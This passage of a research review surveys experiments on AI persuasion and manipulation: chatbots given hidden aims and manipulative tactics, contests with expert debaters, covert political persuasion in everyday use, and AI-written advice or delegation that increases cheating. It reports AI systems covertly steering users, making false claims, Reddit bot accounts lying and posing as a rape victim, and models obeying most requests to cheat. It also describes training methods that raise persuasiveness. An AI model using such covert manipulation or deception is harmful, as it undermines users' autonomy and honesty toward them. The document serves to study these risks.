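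Shen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested existing detectors of manipulation. They built PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement before and after the conversation, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. In four of the six versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful in two of these versions and meant to help in the other two. One chatbot in each pair had a profile of the user.

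The researchers then applied nine automated scores from earlier work on manipulation, deception and persuasion. Eight had practically no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The scoring tools may still be good at recognising tactics, which is what their developers built them to do. But a company that runs one on its chatbot's transcripts will learn very little about how much the chatbot influenced its users.

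An obvious tactic might fail because it makes people suspicious. Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their general impressions of the chatbot without mentioning manipulation. In the financial group, 13% of people who talked to the manipulative chatbot wrote that it seemed to be influencing them, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of strategies. That difference could be due to chance in groups of 38. Most people in both groups called the chatbot helpful.

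Another possibility is that ordinary arguments caused most of the effect. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change in belief as a success for the chatbot, even if accurate information caused it. When the model had a covert goal but was told not to deceive, some of its influence may not have been manipulation under a definition based on method. Their results are stronger evidence that a chatbot with a covert goal can influence people than that manipulative tactics cause the influence.

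### Who changes their mind?

Beliefs in the PUPPET conversations moved by an average of 15.7 points on the 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction. A minority of people moved a long way while many barely moved, and the median change was close to zero. The net change was about 3 points because upward and downward movements largely cancelled out.

Shen and colleagues found that the odds of moving toward the harmful belief were twice as high when the chatbot's aim was harmful. They repeated the experiment with 115 people and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got almost the same average movement, 15.8 points.

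If a model could predict who would be swayed, a developer could intervene before harm occurred, and a manipulator could pick the easiest targets. The researchers gave four language models each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts were moderate, from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points, compared with 15.7 points for predicting that nobody would change. Two of the four models did slightly worse than that baseline. GPT-4o tended to underestimate the shifts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated them.

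These predictions were much more informative than the manipulation detectors, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models had access to each person's starting point, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Adding the participants' demographics, personality scores and values did not consistently improve the predictions. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the chatbot had both a harmful aim and a personal profile of the user, perhaps because its pressure was more obvious in those conversations.

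Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that make people susceptible. In financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem shifted toward harmful options more often. In emotional decisions, people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms did better. Only these two findings reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested more than two dozen factors in each group, so chance alone would produce two or three such findings. Neither dataset provides a reliable profile of people who are easily manipulated.

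### Weaker results in health, and differences in India

King reports that the AI was least effective on health. The chatbot with only a covert goal strengthened 50% of preferences for a supplement, while the cards strengthened 58%. The results don't establish that people are harder to manipulate about their health. With an explicit instruction to manipulate, the chatbot flipped 55% of opposing preferences in health, compared with 49% in policy. The chatbot looks weaker in health mainly because the cards were so effective there.

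Akbulut and colleagues suggest that how the cards were presented may explain this. The health cards looked like customer reviews, such as one from a user who was "out cold in 15 minutes", while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. The chatbot also seems to have performed worse on health. Participants who talked to the version with only a covert goal rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 on health, 4.1 on finance and 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive on health. The researchers think its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

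Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, people in India were more willing to sign petitions, consult advisers and give up part of their bonus, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

These comparisons combine the people who talked to the chatbot with those who read the cards, so they show that people in India responded differently to the study as a whole, not that they are easier or harder for an AI to manipulate. The materials also differed. For example, one of the Indian policies concerned farm subsidies, and the investment funds held Indian companies. A result from Britain or America may well not apply in India, but this study doesn't show whether it would overstate or understate how easily an AI could manipulate people there.

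### How harmful were the choices?

Many of the goals in these experiments would not have harmed the participant. DeepMind's chatbot promoted the steady fund to some people and the risky one to others, and moving to a steadier fund would hardly harm someone. The researchers also counted it as a success for the chatbot when a participant chose to talk to a professional adviser, which would protect most investors from a bad decision.

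Even staking the bonus was a reasonable bet. In the UK version, participants could keep a £1 bonus or invest it, in which case it could grow to £2, stay the same or fall to 50p. Investing would make money on average as long as a rise was more than half as likely as a fall. The chatbot got more people to invest, but that wasn't necessarily a bad choice.

The harm in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues is clearer, but participants were spending imaginary money on behalf of an imaginary buyer. People may follow a chatbot's advice more readily when a mistake has no consequences for them. They may also think the researchers expect them to change their minds, and so say they did.

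In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Neither a conversation with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed how much they chose to donate. But the researchers promised that there was no deception, so the experiment did not test manipulation. It shows only that talking a decision through with an AI does not always change it when real money is involved.

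Another feature of the DeepMind design could have made the chatbot look weaker than it was. The one-sided cards had already pushed the control group in the same direction, so the chatbot's effect compared with receiving no information might be larger than the gap in the table. On the other hand, participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window, because the researchers didn't want them to discover that the campaign groups were invented. Someone making a real donation could look up the charity or ask a friend, which might reduce the chatbot's influence.

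### Why researchers avoid serious harm

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles that underlies American rules on research with people, says researchers should protect participants from harm and obtain their informed consent. Akbulut and colleagues cite it to explain why they could not cause real harm, no matter how useful the data.

Consent is a particular problem in research on covert goals, because a chatbot's goal is no longer covert if participants know it. Ethics boards can approve such deception, but they expect researchers to keep the risks low and explain everything afterwards. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, and afterwards told participants which option was best in each situation and why the others could be harmful. DeepMind's participants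 watched an explanatory video and took a compulsory quiz.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* makes the debriefing part of the experiment. Participants first guess what the chatbot was trying to achieve. The researchers then reveal its hidden incentive and ask them to judge its advice again. This protects the participants and tests whether learning the truth undoes the influence.

These precautions exclude the people and situations that cause the most concern. Shen and colleagues think their dataset may underestimate manipulation when the stakes are higher. A frightened or delusional person could well be easier to steer than a healthy volunteer. But people also have more reason to check advice when their savings or safety depend on it, so researchers can't simply assume that the effects are larger outside the laboratory.

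King writes that DeepMind uses these experiments to help check new models against its safety thresholds, and is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, including those about deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers can also replace the participants with language models simulating users, which lets them make the chatbot as aggressive as they like. When Akbulut and colleagues tried this, 64.5% of the chatbot's replies under explicit instruction contained manipulative cues, about twice the rate with real people. Tests with simulated users can show which manipulative tactics a chatbot uses, but not whether those tactics would work on a real person.

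## How persuasive is AI, and does the effect survive everyday use?

In conversations that researchers arrange, the best chatbots change more minds than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. But when a chatbot inserted a political argument into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks, their opinions hardly changed. Most of this research concerns persuasion in general. The chatbots mainly supplied factual claims, some of them false, so the results show how much an AI can influence people rather than how often it manipulates them.

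### From parity to an advantage

Early studies, taken together, found AI about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

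The individual results varied widely, though, and chance explained only about a quarter of that variation. In some studies GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote a short message about vaccines, while in others Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, held a political conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the subject together explained 82% of the differences between studies. But they had only 12 results, and none of the three factors was significant by itself, so their analysis can't show that AI was becoming more persuasive.

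AI did win some of the contests they included. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering someone's quiz answers than people who were paid extra to do so. In earlier debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 also beat human debaters when it had personal data about its opponent.

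The next studies tested topics on which people hold firmer views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations lasted three to five rounds and changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. Roughly a third of the effect remained over a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

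### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The AI Security Institute's large political experiments mainly tested what makes AI persuasive, and found little benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot. On average, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

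Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size and differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Their most successful method used a second model, which learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest equipment could do the same, whatever safeguards the large companies put on their models. The method added much less to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar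 for the choice to matter.

Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, by contrast, produced no significant gain. A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had modified to refuse fewer requests. They trained it in three stages:

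1. on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively
2. on examples of persuasive arguments
3. on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other.

Researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Texts from the second stage changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than those from the first. The third stage added only 0.03, which could be chance. Texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

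The two studies probably disagree because they started with different models. One model could already hold a competent political conversation, so imitation training improved it little. The other had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website, so it had a lot to gain from imitation. The third stage also reused the data from the second, so it added little new information. The GPT-4 result is harder to explain, since a single written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points in the larger study. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and tested only written texts. Their experiment is decent evidence that training can make a small model more persuasive, but it doesn't reliably show which training method is best.

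A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on how it argues. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

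The same instruction made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce a lot of claims runs out of true ones.

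### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuading, which neither of the studies above did. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to argue using information.

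In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders were:

- 132 ordinary people from an online survey panel
- 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
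- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition
- 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The researchers tried hard to give the experts a fair chance. The debaters chose the policies everyone would argue about and were paid for about eight hours of preparation each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. Each expert group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

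| Persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people. The most persuasive, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4 fewer than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

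For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which could be chance. (The table makes the coaching look even less useful than it was, because it compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.)

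The researchers then handicapped the AI. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Delaying the AI's replies was easy, but the models followed a word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day with this formula:

next limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of the experiment. Its next limit is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies.

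When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), which still put it level with some of the best debaters in the world.

### Why more information persuades

The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. After they adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans. Restricting the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their feeling of being understood by only about 7. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from information rather than rapport.

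The restriction changed the speed and length of replies together, so the result doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. A long, instant reply may also leave people less time to think of objections.

A large number of claims could persuade people in several ways, and the data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The AI would then be triggering a mental shortcut, which is much closer to manipulation.

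But participants were clearly not checking what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims leave about 23 seconds for each, which is too little time to check them all, and rational persuasion depends on people being able to check what they are told.

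### Giving away real money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an answer on a scale without giving anything up. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Earlier work on petition signing had found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told the AI to concentrate on what a single donation achieves.

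Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 12p, but the AI's lead of about 15p is well established.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. The format may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because fundraisers who are used to speaking to people had to type and could not paste in prepared answers. The experiment shows that AI is better than canvassers at raising very small donations by text message, a growing form of fundraising, but not that it would beat them on the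 doorstep.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who answered again about a policy 5 to 10 months after their conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave then.

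An effect that is still detectable after ten months is unlikely to be just politeness toward the researchers, but by then about 85% of it had disappeared. A single conversation can be enough if the person has to decide on the spot, as with a purchase or a bank transfer. To change someone's views permanently, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

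*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether repeated conversations with a chatbot would change political views in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

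In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions. The third group did too, but its members also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

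Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and only on the preregistered one-sided test. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted about 21% of the votes and the covert campaign about 1%, though the covert shift could well be zero.

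Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at all. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. If the secret instructions affected only the people who saw a mention, the effect on those people was:

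0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues make a stricter version of this calculation, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimated effect of 0.068. Under either calculation, rarity can't fully explain why the covert arguments had a weaker effect than the open conversation. If they had been equally powerful, reaching 51% of people would have produced an average effect of about 0.18, five times what the researchers found.

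The covert arguments were also much weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Repetition did not help much either. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for them later received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Another reason is timing, which favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14, about twice the overall figure, though these people were not a random selection. The researchers had planned to measure everyone again four weeks later but cancelled the survey because the covert effect was so small. So nobody knows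 how much of the open conversation's 0.36 would have lasted. If it faded as quickly as in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would have been left after a month. That is still about twice the covert campaign's effect among the people it reached, rather than ten times.

A company that wanted a larger effect could make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder. But even with this restrained version, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Their actual use did not fall measurably during the experiment.

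The study's design may have overstated or understated how well covert persuasion would work in practice. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the payments for using the platform created extra openings for persuasion. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, and the researchers used only written instructions, not the persuasion training that had worked for the AI Security Institute.

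### Does any of this reach people in the real world?

The field experiment came out during a debate over whether AI's persuasiveness in studies carries over to everyday use. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli accepts that the best models out-persuade the best humans in studies. But every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so Tadepalli argues that there should be visible results by now if the ability carried over, and finds none.

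Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is the easy part once they are listening, and that getting them to listen is hard. The costs reflect this. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. That is only a quarter to a half less, even though the chatbot's text costs almost nothing to generate.

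Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion as a whole, which includes building relationships and attracting attention as well as winning arguments. This rating is lower than the laboratory results suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly described manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

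The lack of visible results is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful covert campaign would leave few traces. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. In one counter-example, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts did better than 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The accounts had no trouble reaching people, because the forum's users had asked for arguments.

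These findings may fit together because an AI's average effect on a population is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on those people. Laboratory experiments pay people to take part, so the share is 100%. In ordinary use it can be tiny. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Velez and colleagues. The sceptics are therefore probably right about politics for now. An AI that secretly favours one side will have few chances to influence people, and most of those chances will be with people who are already interested in politics and hard to persuade.

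### What about people who seek long conversations?

The same reasoning does not apply to a lonely or deluded person who talks to a chatbot for hours. The covert chatbot depended on a subject that its users rarely raised, whereas someone who believes that the neighbours are sending coded signals will bring it up every day. They will also read long replies closely and come back before the effect of the last conversation has faded. The 14-minute discussions that Simon and others doubt people would hold without payment are short compared with these conversations.

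Velez and colleagues also had their chatbot argue against what people already thought, whereas a chatbot that reinforces a delusion only has to agree. Users have little reason to resist agreement or even notice it. They were also a little less willing to keep using a chatbot that argued with them. That commercial penalty might disappear for a chatbot that encourages dependence, because lonely users may well prefer it.

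None of this establishes that long conversations are dangerous. No experiment has measured how far a chatbot can move a vulnerable person over weeks, and the advantage AI gets from using many facts may matter little when someone wants comfort. The field experiment provides only hints. The covert effect was larger among people who had used the platform most heavily beforehand, and it was 0.060 among those who trusted the platform compared with 0.021 among those who didn't. The difference by trust could easily be due to chance, as could most of the other subgroup differences.

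An average across thousands of people would also miss a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot pushed one user in a thousand into a serious false belief, moving them by two standard deviations. One or two of the 1,422 people in the covert group would be affected, and the group's average would move by 0.002 standard deviations, well below the experiment's margin of error of about 0.035.

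## Can AI move people to act, even against their own moral standards?

A few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can get people to sign real petitions, and a paragraph of AI-written advice can make people more likely to lie for a small payment. Nobody has tested whether an AI could talk someone into a serious crime, because no ethics board would allow it. Any conclusion about crime therefore has to be extrapolated from much smaller acts.

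### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 14,779 UK adults, whether talking to an AI could get people to sign petitions. Real organisations were running the petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to get them to sign one petition without revealing this aim. A control group instead discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with an AI.

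The researchers then asked whether the participant wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. DeepMind's chatbot had increased agreement to sign by only about 7 points, but DeepMind's control group had read one-sided arguments, while the control group in these experiments read nothing about the petition.

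For the second experiment, the researchers wrote instructions for eight strategies, most of them taken from earlier research on getting people to act:

- stirring up empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions of an injustice
- planning exactly when, where and how the person will act (21.2 points)
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- leading the person from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge (20.6 points)
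- getting the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing
- giving facts about the issue (16.2 points)
- giving evidence of what one person's action achieves
- letting the model choose freely among all of these (23.7 points)

The effects of the other four strategies ranged from 16.2 to 20.6 points. The pledge strategy is a conversational version of the experiment in which homeowners who first accepted a tiny road-safety sign became more willing to accept an ugly one. No single technique was essential, since even the weakest raised signing substantially.

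The new strategies don't explain all of the improvement between the two experiments. Both experiments included the instruction to give facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. Newer models or different petitions probably account for much of the rest of the gain.

### Acting without a change of mind

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot versions which changed the most minds also collected the most signatures, as they should have if people signed because the chatbot had convinced them. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

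The first experiment had 15 data points and the second had 8, too few to rule out a real connection. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

The results on information are more convincing. Where participants said they had learned more, their attitudes had changed more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they were no more likely to have signed (−0.15). Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. Most contests between AI and human persuaders measured opinions, so their results may be a poor guide to which is better at getting people to act.

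The conversations changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while they increased signing mainly among those who had. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, though they checked that the pattern wasn't simply due to supporters having no room left to move up the attitude scale. Political scientists call the increase in action among existing supporters mobilisation. Many people agree with a cause but have never acted on it, and a chatbot that asks them at the right moment can get them to act without changing their minds.

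The conversation had less effect on more demanding acts. In the first experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Donations from the participants' own bonuses, which ranged from 50p to £4, rose by 8p.

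A chatbot with no instruction to persuade may not change what people do at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants found ChatGPT's advice on a charity donation much more convincing than another person's, but they didn't give more. ChatGPT seems to have adapted its advice to the participants. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

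An AI's agreement is harmless when someone is deciding how much to give to charity, but it could serve as permission for someone inclined to do something wrong.

### Advice that encourages cheating

Psychologists often measure dishonesty with a die. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked people to roll one in private and report the result. Participants earned 50p for each point they reported, up to £3 for a 6, although the researchers paid only a random tenth of them. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, so they couldn't tell who had lied. But honest reports would average 3.5, and a sixth of them would be sixes, so the researchers could measure how much the group lied as a whole by how far its reports exceeded those figures.

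Before rolling, most participants read a short text that advised them either to report honestly or to lie. Other people had written some of the texts. GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, had learned from texts like these and written the rest. The experiment had 1,817 participants in nine groups. These are the results for people who got no advice and for those who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written theirs:

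| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI, for honesty | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Human, for honesty | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| AI, for lying | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Human, for lying | 4.58 | 38.9% |

The share of sixes gives an estimate of how many people told the biggest lie. Suppose that a fraction x of those who rolled a lower number claimed a six, and that nobody who rolled a six reported less. Then:

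share of sixes = 1/6 + (5/6) × x

Among people who did not roll a six, about 5% falsely reported one when they received no advice, compared with about 19% when an AI advised them to lie. Others told smaller lies, such as reporting a 2 as a 4, so the total number of liars was higher. Still, about four in five did not claim a false six, even though the AI's advice encouraged it and nobody could have caught them.

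Advice to be honest made no difference. One explanation is that people already know they shouldn't lie, so hearing it again adds nothing, while advice to lie gives them an excuse. Participants who knew the source and read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale) and more common than those who read advice to be honest did. But they gave these ratings after reporting their own roll, so some may have been justifying a lie they had just told.

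Telling people that an AI had written the advice also made no difference. Their average report was then 4.61. People who weren't told guessed the source correctly half the time, no better than chance.

Other people can also treat bad advice as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could spend their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly. They gave lighter punishments to those who had followed selfish advice and heavier ones to those who had ignored advice to be generous. They held people more responsible for following advice from an AI than from a human, but did not punish them more heavily.

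In some settings, people respond differently to influence from an AI than from a human. In workplace experiments, participants played a personnel officer whose manager told them to cut a single parent's pay by more than other employees'. They complied less when the manager was an AI. An AI's orders may lack the authority of a human boss's, whereas advice only has to give people a reason to do what they were already tempted to do.

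The dishonest advice was a single paragraph written by a weak model. A current model could answer a person's doubts in conversation, which might make the effect larger. But a commercial chatbot may refuse to encourage cheating.

### Leaving the cheating to a machine

AI can also increase dishonesty without manipulating anyone's judgement. If a person wants to cheat and an AI system does it for them, cheating may feel less like their own act.

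Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with another version of the die task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers knew every roll, so they could classify each participant as honest or dishonest instead of estimating lying from a group average.

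Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest left the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Method | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | The examples were accurate | About 50% |
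| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | The dial was at "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first.

The researchers' explanation is that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the program to work out how to get it. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, co-author Zoe Rahwan says that using AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

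The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Even a setting one notch from full accuracy toward profit counted as at least partial cheating. Some participants may not have thought of choosing profit as lying, although the researchers got similar results when they changed the labels. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to dismiss, because those participants specified exactly which false numbers to report.

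When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as most chatbot users do, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked AI to cheat no more often than they asked human assistants. But AI models carried out about 95% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though obeying would have earned the humans money.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax on participants' earnings that went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. The models obeyed about 60% of the requests for full evasion. Participants also intended to evade slightly more tax when an AI would file the report, asking it to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for a human assistant.

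These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates for current ones may be quite different. But the human refusals suggest that AI could remove a safeguard. A person who wants to do something dishonest often needs help from someone else, who may object, and a compliant AI system can provide that help instead.

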